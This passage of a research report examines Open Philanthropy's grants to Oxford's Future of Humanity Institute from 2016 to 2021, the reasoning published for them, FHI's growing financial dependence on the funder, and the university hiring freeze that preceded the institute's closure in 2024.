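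FHI did much more to make the idea respectable. MIRI's case had lacked impressive endorsements in 2012. Two years later Bostrom made nearly the same case in a book from Oxford, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later led OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. The endorsements mattered more to Karnofsky than Bostrom's credentials, because those were in philosophy. But by 2016 Karnofsky, who might once have discounted Bostrom for lacking the right expertise, had concluded that no academic field had real expertise in the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

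The institute also supplied people who would have been hard to replace. GiveWell estimated in August 2015 that FHI and MIRI each had an annual budget of about $1 million, and only a couple of other new organizations worked on the same problems. Open Philanthropy would not enter a field without the right person to run the programme, so without Dewey it might have had to wait or hire from MIRI, whose reputation among AI researchers was weaker. But Dewey did not start as a contractor until 2015, when Karnofsky already believed in the risk, so Dewey could have influenced only the decision to make it a priority and how Open Philanthropy carried that out.

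FHI therefore probably had more effect on when Open Philanthropy took up AI risk, and on who did the work, than on whether it did so. The main reason to doubt this is that Karnofsky gave so much weight to the book's reception. If the June 2014 note was only a passing guess, he might have dropped the idea without that confirmation.

### What the evidence cannot settle

Nearly all of this depends on Karnofsky's account of his own thinking. He published the retrospective in September 2016, four months after announcing the priority, and called it a simplified summary. He qualified several of his memories with "as I recall", and he was not sure why he had begun to think harder about MIRI in 2011. People tend to attribute gradual changes of mind to events they remember well, and a bestseller is easier to remember than dozens of conversations. He also had some reason to prefer an explanation based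 on evidence to one based on friendship, though he raised the possibility of friendship himself. His account does not include Cari Tuna's reasons, although she also had to approve every grant recommendation that year.

Later sources don't make up for this. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes the 2015 report as the organization's "first brief look" at the field, but the report itself refers to several years of informal discussions and a significant amount of reading, in addition to the investigation that began in January 2014. Karnofsky is no longer a detached witness. He joined Anthropic in 2025, and his wife is its president and a co-founder, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His 2016 retrospective is more useful than anything he might write now, because he wrote it before Anthropic existed.

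Private records from the time could settle much of this question. Karnofsky's emails and notes from before July 2014 might show how likely he thought the risk was before and after he skimmed the book. If he was already confident beforehand, the book and its reception deserve less credit than he gave them. His correspondence with Beckstead and Shulman might show whether he adopted their arguments before or after he heard similar ones from AI researchers. Lempel and Steinhardt's reports from Puerto Rico would show what persuaded them there. Dated forecasts from the three advisors would show whether they reached their estimates separately or converged by talking to one another.

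An early copy of the essay on hits-based giving would also help. Open Philanthropy revised the essay to fit its 2017 policy of not discussing personal relationships, so the original may include more about who knew whom.

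## The grants to FHI, 2016–2021, and the reasons given for them

Open Philanthropy published an explanation, sometimes a very short one, for each grant it listed under FHI's name. It made the first grant in September 2016, four months after Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority.

### Eight grants worth $20.4 million

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI in its database.

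| Date | Amount | Purpose | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $115,652 | Hiring Piers Millett to work on biosecurity | To FHI |
| March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support, mainly for reserves and junior staff | To FHI |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy | To FHI, in a series of awards |
| February 2020 | $939,263 | New places for doctoral students | To FHI |
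| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme | To FHI, in two grants |
| 2021 | $3,121,861 | Programmes for early-career researchers | Through the University of Oxford |
| August 2021 | $30,000 | A survey of economists | To FHI |
| November 2021 | $400,000 | Administration and operations | Through Effective Ventures Foundation UK |

The grants total $20,439,235, about 60% of it from the 2018 award. Not all of this money was for AI. Open Philanthropy lists only the 2017 grant, less than a tenth of the total, under AI risk. The 2018 award also covered biosecurity and macrostrategy, and its published description does not break down the amount by area.

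Grants after the 2018 award came to about $6.1 million, 93% of it for doctoral students and other early-career researchers. The two smallest grants of 2021 were for a survey of economists and for administration. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates the survey to August. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey*, which reproduces the funder's description, says the survey asked economists how likely global growth was to increase significantly. That is close to asking whether they expected something like Karnofsky's transformative AI. The $400,000 for administration went through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, an effective altruism charity outside the university. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates it to November 2021.

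The list under FHI's name leaves out some grants that FHI benefited from. The largest was £1.5 million ($1,835,390), which Open Philanthropy recommended in December 2022 for the Oxford office space that FHI shared with several other organizations. It appears under a different recipient, in Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*. Open Philanthropy also gave $776,271 to the university and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) for an office that FHI would share with three other groups. In May 2020, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*, Open Philanthropy gave $450,000 to FHI's AI governance team through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

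Adding all three brings the total to about $23.5 million, but that overstates what FHI received because other groups also used the offices. Open Philanthropy paid for Oxford office space again in 2023 and 2024 but did not mention FHI in its descriptions of those grants. So $20.4 million is a reasonable minimum for what Open Philanthropy committed to FHI, with perhaps $2 million or $3 million more in indirect support.

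### The case for the 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) contains the only full public argument for funding FHI, and also covers the 2016 grant to hire Millett. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) explains that staff thought of the two grants as one and separated them for logistical reasons. The public explanation of the 2016 grant therefore appeared six months after the award.

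The 2017 grant was £1,620,452 of general support, which a recipient may spend as it sees fit. FHI had told Open Philanthropy that it planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and spend the rest on new junior staff. FHI took in and spent about £1 million a year, so its reserves would grow from roughly four months of spending to sixteen.

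Most of FHI's income came from academic grants, which arrive in large sums at unpredictable times. With so little in reserve, the institute often had to make job offers conditional on the success of a pending grant application, and it could not promise to keep researchers on between grants. Open Philanthropy thought a little over a year of reserves would solve both problems. FHI's other funders at the time included FLI, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individual donors.

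Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, investigated the grant, and the case for it rests largely on his judgment. He considered Bostrom a particularly original and insightful thinker about AI, global catastrophic risks and technology strategy. He thought *Superintelligence* was FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far, and he had the impression that it had raised awareness of the subject. One of the main benefits he hoped for was an increase in Bostrom's output. He also credited FHI's other researchers with breadth, philosophical sophistication and values in line with effective altruism.

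Open Philanthropy added that FHI collaborated on technical safety research with DeepMind, which it considered one of the leading AI developers. It knew of no other group with a comparable focus on the strategic questions AI raised, or a comparable record of work on them. It also called FHI a "shovel-ready" opportunity, meaning that the institute could use money at once. This mattered a good deal to a funder short of AI grants to make, though it was little indication of how good the results would be.

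### The reservations in 2017

Open Philanthropy published four reservations alongside this case:

- FHI's junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior scientist of the kind who normally runs a laboratory. They might choose better projects, or carry them out better, with more guidance.
- A substantial fraction of FHI's most important work seemed to be Bostrom's own. His work already had funding, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance, so extra money might bring much less than a proportional return.
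- FHI had relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.
- Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology seemed somewhat limited. This could reduce its credibility on those subjects or cause it to miss important points.

Open Philanthropy was optimistic about the fourth problem because FHI was hiring Millett and had recently recruited people with machine learning backgrounds. It thought Bostrom left junior staff alone deliberately, and that this was not necessarily unreasonable. A philosopher who writes a book like *Superintelligence* may well do more good by writing another than by supervising ten people.

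The concern about Bostrom was the most serious because it bears on how much a funder should give. Suppose, for illustration, that he produced 70% of the value of FHI's work and the rest of the staff produced 30%. If a grant doubled the rest of the staff with equally good recruits, the value of FHI's work would rise by 30%. With recruits half as good, it would rise by 15%. Either increase might be worth funding, though both are far short of doubling the value of FHI's work.

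The concern is also hard to reconcile with Beckstead's hope that the grant would increase Bostrom's output, since it is not obvious how more money would help Bostrom if his work already had funding. Larger reserves might have spared him some grant applications and worry about salaries, though Open Philanthropy did not make that argument. The plan for the money did limit the problem, because more than 60% of the grant was for reserves, which would be useful even if extra junior researchers produced little.

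Staff ended with six questions for follow-up: whom FHI had hired and what those people had produced, what its most important research had been, whether the reserves had proved useful, how its work with AI companies was going, whether it had won other grants, and what Millett had done. The answers would have given a funder a fair basis for deciding how much to give next.

### The July 2018 award

Sixteen months later Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger sum. The current version of its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 of this, and the rest depended on "successful hiring". The two figures are easy to confuse because the ceiling is in pounds and the database shows only the committed amount, in dollars.

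The university announced the award in October 2018. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) described a gift of up to £13.3 million from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, with £6 million committed up front and more set aside for recruiting staff. It called the gift the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

An earlier version of the funder's description explains the difference. Good Ventures' copy from September 2019 gives a ceiling of £13,328,434, which rounds to Oxford's figure. Open Philanthropy later raised the ceiling by exactly £100,000. The £6 million was only the first instalment, so it is consistent with the larger committed sum. Open Philanthropy updated the amounts in November 2018, June 2019, September 2019, December 2020 and January 2021, as more of the conditional money was confirmed.

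To estimate how much of the ceiling Open Philanthropy eventually committed, we need to convert the dollars back into pounds. It did not publish the exchange rates it used for this award, but it converted other grants at about the same time. In 2018 it valued £2,000,000 for CEA at $2,688,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2018)*, or about $1.34 to the pound. Its May 2020 grant to FHI implies a rate of $1.22, and a June 2021 grant in Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2021)* implies $1.39.

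| Dollars per pound | Committed amount in pounds | Share of the £13.4 million ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 (May 2020) | £10.0 million | 75% |
| 1.34 (2018) | £9.1 million | 68% |
| 1.39 (June 2021) | £8.8 million | 65% |

Open Philanthropy committed between two thirds and three quarters of the maximum, depending on the exchange rate. The 2021 rate is the least likely to apply, because $12,066,809.93, more than 98% of the final total, had been committed by September 2019. The last two updates added about $184,000, and Open Philanthropy apparently never committed the remaining roughly £4 million under this award.

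Open Philanthropy did not explain the gap. The obvious explanation for at least part of it is that the money depended on hiring, and the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring in 2020. Some of the separate grants for doctoral students and research scholars in 2020 and 2021 may also have paid for things this award would otherwise have covered.

### What the award was for

The award supported work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy. Its largest parts would pay for a new education and training programme and help FHI keep and attract people in biosecurity and AI governance.

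The training programme was the Research Scholars Programme, which let people early in their careers work on the questions FHI cared about. According to the Oxford Martin School, the award would cover the programme's costs until 2021 and fund up to eight graduate students. Beckstead said in the same announcement that he hoped the money would expand FHI's work and give "a range of talented new people" a way into the field. This matches Dewey's strategy of enlarging the field.

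The governance team was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then housed at FHI. Anderljung, its head of operations, said it focused on the political challenges that transformative AI would create. Open Philanthropy had already funded part of this work through its 2017 grant.

More than two years after the award, Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* gave a fuller reason for supporting GovAI. He argued that a funder in AI governance often cannot tell whether achieving a particular goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. This uncertainty greatly lowers the value of pushing for either result. If a policy has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is only 20 units, even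 if the campaign for it is certain to succeed.

Muehlhauser therefore wanted to fund research into which goals were worth pursuing, and the training of people who could act on the answers. He gave GovAI as an example of both. This makes FHI's inexperience in advocacy look less damaging than it did in 2017, since GovAI could be useful without lobbying.

### Did the award answer the earlier reservations?

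The 2018 award was worth up to about eight times the 2017 grant in pounds, and the committed amount was about six times as large in dollars. Open Philanthropy's public explanation was shorter, at about 160 words compared with roughly 800 in 2017. It contained no list of strengths, no reservations and no answers to the six follow-up questions. Readers have to use what the money was for to infer how Open Philanthropy weighed its earlier doubts.

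On that evidence, Open Philanthropy had a partial answer to the concern about Bostrom. It directed the largest parts of the 2018 award to training, biosecurity and AI governance, which did not depend on his writing more books. After mainly backing an institute whose best work came from him in 2017, it was now paying to build several teams around him. If those teams had capable leaders of their own, his share of FHI's past output would be a poor guide to what the new money could achieve.

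The award also addressed some of the gaps in expertise. It paid for more people in biosecurity, and GovAI gave FHI a group that specialized in policy. It is less clear whether the award addressed the gap in machine learning. In its announcement, Oxford listed technical AI safety among the fields the money would support, but Open Philanthropy did not name it among the largest parts of the package.

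The case looks weakest on supervision. The Research Scholars Programme had someone in charge, which was better than leaving new recruits entirely to themselves. But Open Philanthropy had worried that FHI's junior researchers lacked guidance, and it was now paying the institute to take on many more of them. It may have had good reason to think that FHI had solved the problem, but it did not publish that reason.

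Open Philanthropy made part of the money conditional on hiring, which let it keep the remainder if FHI could not find suitable people. The condition is much less useful as a test of quality, because it did not depend on what the new hires produced.

The award could also be justified even if FHI had not overcome its weaknesses. Suppose the good an institute does rises with the logarithm of its budget, a common way to model steeply diminishing returns. Then the value of one more pound is inversely proportional to the budget. FHI had been spending about £1 million a year, and the full ceiling would have added about £4.5 million a year. At £5.5 million, an extra pound would do less than a fifth as much good as at £1 million. The grant may still be right if a pound spent elsewhere would do even less good. Open Philanthropy had plenty of money and few places to spend it on this problem, so it could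 rationally accept a much lower return than a small donor would.

The sum also mattered less to Open Philanthropy than to FHI. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that recommended grants for 2018 came to well over $100 million, excluding about $70 million connected with GiveWell. The three-year commitment to FHI was less than an eighth of the non-GiveWell total. Hits-based giving allows a funder to take a risk of that size without strong evidence, but it doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy published a list of doubts about a $2 million grant and not about a $12 million one.

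Open Philanthropy may have investigated more thoroughly than its short public write-up suggests. Its decision-makers worked from internal documents, and Beckstead knew the institute better than almost any outsider. The missing explanation matters mostly to people outside Open Philanthropy, who cannot tell whether the doubts of 2017 had gone away or were no longer being published.

### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

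By 2019 Open Philanthropy was unhappy with how it decided the size of such grants. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how it was trying to fix this by asking a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers, rather than a single programme officer, to set the amounts for many of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community.

The committee worked in four steps:

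1. The organizations submitted material for the members to read.
2. The members met to discuss it, including how much more money each organization could use.
3. Each member divided a fixed budget among the organizations, and could set some aside for later.
4. Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations to get the size of each grant.

Averaging gives one enthusiast more influence than a majority vote would. If three members propose $1 million, $2 million and $6 million for the same institute, the average is $3 million, although two of the three wanted less. Under majority rule, the middle figure of $2 million would probably win. Open Philanthropy chose averages to leave room for individual judgment, in keeping with Karnofsky's distrust of compromise. The fixed budget limits an enthusiast's influence, because a member who wants more for FHI has to take it from another organization or from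 savings.

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the change. It had struggled to reach satisfying judgments about how large its grants should be as these organizations grew. It also had trouble understanding their strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of their funding it provided. It admitted that it was not overseeing and vetting them as much as it ideally wanted to, and that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations went deeper than they did. It did not name FHI in this admission, but the committee set the amounts of FHI's next three large grants.

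A committee helps more when its members make different mistakes. Suppose five members each typically misjudge the right grant by $1 million. If their errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to about $450,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, because the members read the same documents and trust the same people, averaging reduces it only to about $820,000. Open Philanthropy described the committee's members as "a small set of close-in people", who discussed the grants before voting. The committee probably gave it some protection against one person's quirks, but much less against assumptions the members all shared.

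The first of the three grants, in February 2020, paid for doctoral places, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. The second, in May, was for new research scholars and is described in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. The third, in 2021, was for early-career programmes. It was worth almost twice as much as the second and was to last two years. Open Philanthropy linked this grant to its aim of enlarging the community of people who study humanity's long-run future.

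In all three write-ups, Open Philanthropy wrote in nearly the same words that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, and that the committee's combined judgments had determined the figure. But the 2018 write-up has no pros and cons, so the reference leads back to the list from March 2017. Open Philanthropy wrote that list for a grant of $2 million, when FHI spent about £1 million a year and had no Research Scholars Programme. Four years later, the list was still the fullest public case for funding the institute.

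Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two specialist teams.

### How the reasoning compares with that for MIRI

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI much more closely than FHI, but gave MIRI much less money. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 for MIRI and explained the decision at great length. MIRI submitted five recent results from its most theoretical line of research, on the mathematical foundations of how an AI system reasons and makes decisions. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors and eight outside academics reviewed the papers between them. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, and staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

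They judged that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on this research, and tentatively that it had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other work they might fund. The five results together seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had correctly predicted that, without much more discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not its research was good. A funder therefore could not tell from their reaction whether the research was good.

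Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the money anyway. It was unsure of its assessment, partly because Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It also wanted a larger and more varied pool of safety researchers. It thought MIRI deserved credit for describing the value alignment problem early and in detail, and called MIRI "shovel-ready", the term it later used for FHI. Any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year seemed defensible, and staff chose $500,000 largely to signal how strongly they endorsed the organization.

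Open Philanthropy supported the two institutes for similar reasons: they had worked on the problem early, held values close to its own and could use money at once. But it judged their research differently. It sent MIRI's papers to specialists, while its published case for FHI depended on Beckstead's opinion of Bostrom and his book. This was partly because a computer scientist could check MIRI's proofs, while there was no established group of experts on the long-run strategy of AI to review *Superintelligence*. Still, Open Philanthropy could have asked economists, political scientists or machine-learning researchers to assess parts of FHI's work, and it did not report doing so.

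In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI, giving it $3.75 million over three years with the aim of providing about half of its budget. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* cites two changes. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Most of its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, but it now had a firmer basis for thinking that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

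FHI's increase nine months later was larger, and Open Philanthropy published no comparable new evidence for it. But in 2020, when the committee set a $7,703,750 grant for MIRI, Open Philanthropy justified it with almost the same sentence about past pros and cons that it was using for FHI.

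## Whether FHI came to depend on Open Philanthropy

In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI up to £13.4 million over three years. FHI had been spending only about £1 million a year. Three tests help show whether this made FHI dependent: what share of its income came from Open Philanthropy, how many months it could have lasted without that money, and whether other funders could have replaced it. By these tests, FHI was fairly independent in early 2017 and probably very dependent two years later. But Open Philanthropy never withdrew its support. It was still paying for FHI's offices in December 2022, and it was the university that closed the institute.

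### Income before and after 2016

FHI had relied on one main funder before. Sandberg reports that about 60% of its money between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, the part of the university that James Martin's gift had created. The insurer Amlin gave about 20% and private donors the other 20%. These percentages are based on a total of a little over £4 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. That total seems to leave out the European Union's money for research on human enhancement and FLI's 2015 grants, so the Martin School's true share was probably below 60%.

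| Source | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| FLI, to FHI researchers | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | By early 2017 | €2 million |
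| Open Philanthropy, general support | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy, three-year award | 2018 | Up to £13.4 million |

According to the Oxford Martin School, its funding for FHI ended in 2015. FHI quickly found other money. Its researchers won $1.8 million in FLI's first round of grants, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty, where the precautionary principle gives poor guidance. The Leverhulme Trust also began funding FHI at about the time it backed a new centre on the future of intelligence, in which FHI took part. By March 2017 FHI was taking in about £1 million a year, more than twice its average over the previous decade.

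So FHI had already lost its largest funder once and recovered. The recovery was partly luck, because *Superintelligence* had just made FHI's subject popular. A little of the new money may have come from Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about a sixth of FLI's grant round.

The 2018 award made Open Philanthropy by far FHI's largest funder. FHI was part of the university and filed no accounts of its own, so any figure for its later income is an estimate. If its other funders went on giving £1 million a year, Open Philanthropy would have provided 82% of FHI's income at the award's ceiling of about £4.5 million a year. It actually committed about £9 million at the 2018 exchange rate, or £3 million a year, which gives 75% on the same assumption. If the other funders had doubled their giving, Open Philanthropy's share would still have been 60%, about the same as the Martin School's in the first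 decade. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had aimed to provide only about half of MIRI's budget.

These are shares of the money funders promised. FHI left a large part of the 2018 award unspent, so Open Philanthropy probably paid for a smaller share of the institute's work.

### How long FHI could have lasted

Open Philanthropy planned for its 2017 grant to raise FHI's reserves from about four months of spending to sixteen. Those figures measure how long FHI could have lasted with no income. Its income and spending were roughly equal before the grant, so it could have continued without Open Philanthropy as long as its other funders kept paying.

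If FHI had lost only Open Philanthropy's funding, it could have survived for a number of years equal to its reserves divided by the annual gap between its spending and its income from other funders. The table is based on the assumptions that the other funders gave £1 million a year and that the reserves stayed at £1.327 million after 2017.

| Annual spending | Reserves | Months if all income stopped | Months if only Open Philanthropy stopped |
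|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million, before the 2017 grant | £0.327 million | 3.9 | No gap to fill |
| £1 million, after the 2017 grant | £1.327 million | 15.9 | No gap to fill |
| £3 million | £1.327 million | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| £5.5 million | £1.327 million | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The expansion Open Philanthropy funded in 2018 could therefore have removed the financial security it had given FHI in 2017. Reserves adequate for an institute spending £1 million a year would have lasted less than three months at FHI's full planned size.

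FHI's position was safer than the last row suggests. Open Philanthropy committed £6 million of the award at the start, and money promised years in advance works partly as a reserve. FHI's staff were also on temporary contracts, so the institute could have shrunk as these ran out. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding FHI in 2019, the institute would probably have lost many of the people it had hired since 2017, but it would not necessarily have closed.

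### Whether other funders could have replaced it

Replacing £3 million a year would have been much harder than replacing the Martin School's funding. Apart from Musk, no other large private funder of work on AI risk had appeared by 2017. Academic funders were unlikely to provide that much because, as Sandberg points out, they prefer prestigious research that has a clear target and obviously belongs to one discipline.

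Some money was available from other funders. In August 2020 a fund that pools donations from effective altruists gave $200,000 to the Future of Humanity Foundation, a new charity outside the university, according to EA Funds' *July 2020* (2020). The charity was meant to ease FHI's administrative bottlenecks and help it hire. It was modeled on the Forethought Foundation, which did the same for the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research group.

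The new charity was not very independent of Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's main grants to FHI, also advised the fund, though he took no part in this decision. Open Charities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation* lists him as a trustee of the charity and Bostrom as its chair. The other trustees were Jaan Tallinn, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs at FHI.

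A larger potential donor appeared in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, was planning to give away a great deal of money. According to Ough, FHI staff were among the many people who travelled that summer between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. His business collapsed in the autumn, and the fraud damaged the reputation of the whole effective altruism movement. Most of FHI's possible new donors belonged to that movement, so an event that drove one away might easily affect the others.

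Oxford's procedures also favoured one large donor over many small ones. FHI's staff had a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. This was the work it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. At five minutes an email, that is more than 25 hours. If every grant took about as much work, ten grants of £100,000 would need ten times the effort of one grant of £1 million. This one case may not be typical, but it suggests why FHI might have found it hard to raise money from more donors.

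### Security or freedom

The usual argument against relying on one funder is that it can change its mind. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. An institute with a single funder then has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. An institute with four funders that give equal amounts and decide independently has about a 0.4% chance of losing three or more of them, though it has a 34% chance of losing at least one.

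FHI had particular reason to worry about a change of view among the few people who made Open Philanthropy's big decisions, because it could redirect the whole organization. FHI's staff knew Beckstead well, which probably made the funding feel more secure, but they would have had less protection if he had left or lost confidence in them.

The counterargument is that FHI had lost time and focus under its earlier funders. Sandberg quotes a complaint from FHI's early years that, because private donors gave too little, it had to "chase academic funding pots" and then do less relevant work. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. But Sandberg concedes that it may have done a fair amount of this research to satisfy grants, and that the spread of topics raised concern about a lack of focus.

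Amlin, the clearest example, paid FHI £0.9 million to study whether insurers were creating a shared danger by relying on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes. The project ended in 2015 with a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later handed it to another Oxford group. If Amlin provided a fifth of FHI's income over the decade, a good deal of the institute's effort went into a subject it would probably not have chosen.

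By contrast, Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's money as generous and unrestricted. That is fair for the 2017 grant but less so for the 2018 award, which was for named areas and partly conditional on FHI hiring people, though FHI wanted to work in those areas. The new funding let researchers set up their own groups, and FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. For an institute that cared more about its subject than its size, this was probably worth some loss of security.

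The danger that critics of concentrated funding would have predicted did not arrive. Open Philanthropy kept recommending grants, and FHI still shrank.

### The freeze on hiring and fundraising

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Sandberg gives only the year, but Ough puts the start of the hiring freeze in late 2020. Ough says it covered both new staff and new research scholars, although it was occasionally relaxed after negotiation. Open Philanthropy had given FHI £1,298,023 in May to pay for new research scholars, so the freeze restricted their recruitment within months of the grant.

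The hiring freeze meant that FHI could not readily use the money it had. The fundraising freeze also prevented it from looking for other donors to reduce its reliance on Open Philanthropy. Because FHI could claim the rest of the 2018 award only by hiring, a decision by the faculty could cut off money that Open Philanthropy was willing to give.

FHI's difficulties with hiring seem to have started before the freeze. Open Philanthropy's commitments under the award had almost stopped growing by September 2019, about a year before Ough's date for the freeze. This fits Sandberg's remark that the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring even before it imposed the freezes, and Bostrom's recollection of new rules and procedures in 2019 and 2020. But commitments may have slowed because of the award's three-year schedule, so the slowdown does not prove obstruction.

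There is no public figure for how much FHI left unspent. Sandberg says only that it was a large part of the £13.3 million. If he was counting the roughly £4 million that Open Philanthropy apparently never committed, that could be most or all of what he meant. If he meant money that FHI had already received, the total would be larger. There is also no public account of what happened to any money that remained when FHI closed.

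FHI also lost staff. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions, though its founder, Allan Dafoe, also took a job at DeepMind that year. That August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed and led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. The three largest parts of the 2018 award were for the Research Scholars Programme, AI governance and biosecurity, so within three years FHI had lost the leaders of two of them. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

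In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. The university had suspended him for part of 2023 while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996, but it told him that this had nothing to do with the closure.

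### The faculty's side

The faculty has not explained its decisions in public. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment when Ough asked him for an interview. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with the short statement it had issued when FHI closed. The statement did not mention the freezes. In it, the university said that it regularly reviews how it organizes research, that it had decided to close the institute after such a review, and that it recognized FHI's contribution.

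Most of the evidence therefore comes from FHI's own people. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the freezes and other measures were meant to throttle the institute's work. Although they had experienced the effects first-hand, they could only infer the motive.

Some of them also gave evidence that FHI had harmed its own relations with the university. FHI's staff annoyed the university by using Gmail instead of the university's email system and by travelling without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at FHI before its large grants from Open Philanthropy, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter said that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the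 university. Sandberg concluded that FHI had not invested enough in university politics.

These facts can support a reasonable case for the faculty. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. An office set up for a philosophy faculty had to process appointments for biologists and computer scientists, often on short contracts and at a pace FHI thought urgent. If the office could not keep up, a pause in hiring was sensible. That reasoning is less convincing for the ban on fundraising, since FHI might have raised money for more administrators. It also doesn't explain why the restrictions lasted for years.

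The Global Priorities Institute was also a young institute, belonged to the same faculty and took money from Open Philanthropy, yet it outlived FHI. So neither the faculty's bureaucracy nor Open Philanthropy's money was enough on its own to close an institute. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric than FHI and easier for academics to understand, which may have helped it. If it also placed fewer demands on the faculty's administrators, its survival is weaker evidence about the bureaucracy's effect.

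Open Philanthropy's money may still have contributed to FHI's end. It paid for growth that the faculty could not or would not manage, and it made FHI less dependent on the peer-reviewed papers that the faculty valued. At one point FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and FHI's staff said Oxford reacted badly. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's account shows that some of FHI's relations with Oxford were already poor before the large grants began.

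To save FHI, staff discussed appointing a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom, joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics faculty and leaving the university altogether. A lack of money doesn't appear to have stopped any of these plans. Staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, and they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of blocking the transfer. By then FHI depended on the university for permission to operate and for much of its prestige, neither of which a donor could supply.

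### How grants continued during the freeze

Between 2021 and the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.4 million for FHI or the offices it shared, despite a fundraising freeze that should have stopped new grants. The grants for administration and office space, roughly two fifths of the total, went to Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. This let Open Philanthropy pay for things FHI needed without sending the money through the faculty's accounts.

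The Future of Humanity Foundation offered a similar route, but on a small scale. It took in £270,351 and spent £72,821 in the financial year to March 2022, according to Open Charities. Its entire income that year would have covered about a quarter of FHI's annual budget in 2017. The charity could buy administrative help but could not appoint anyone to a university post.

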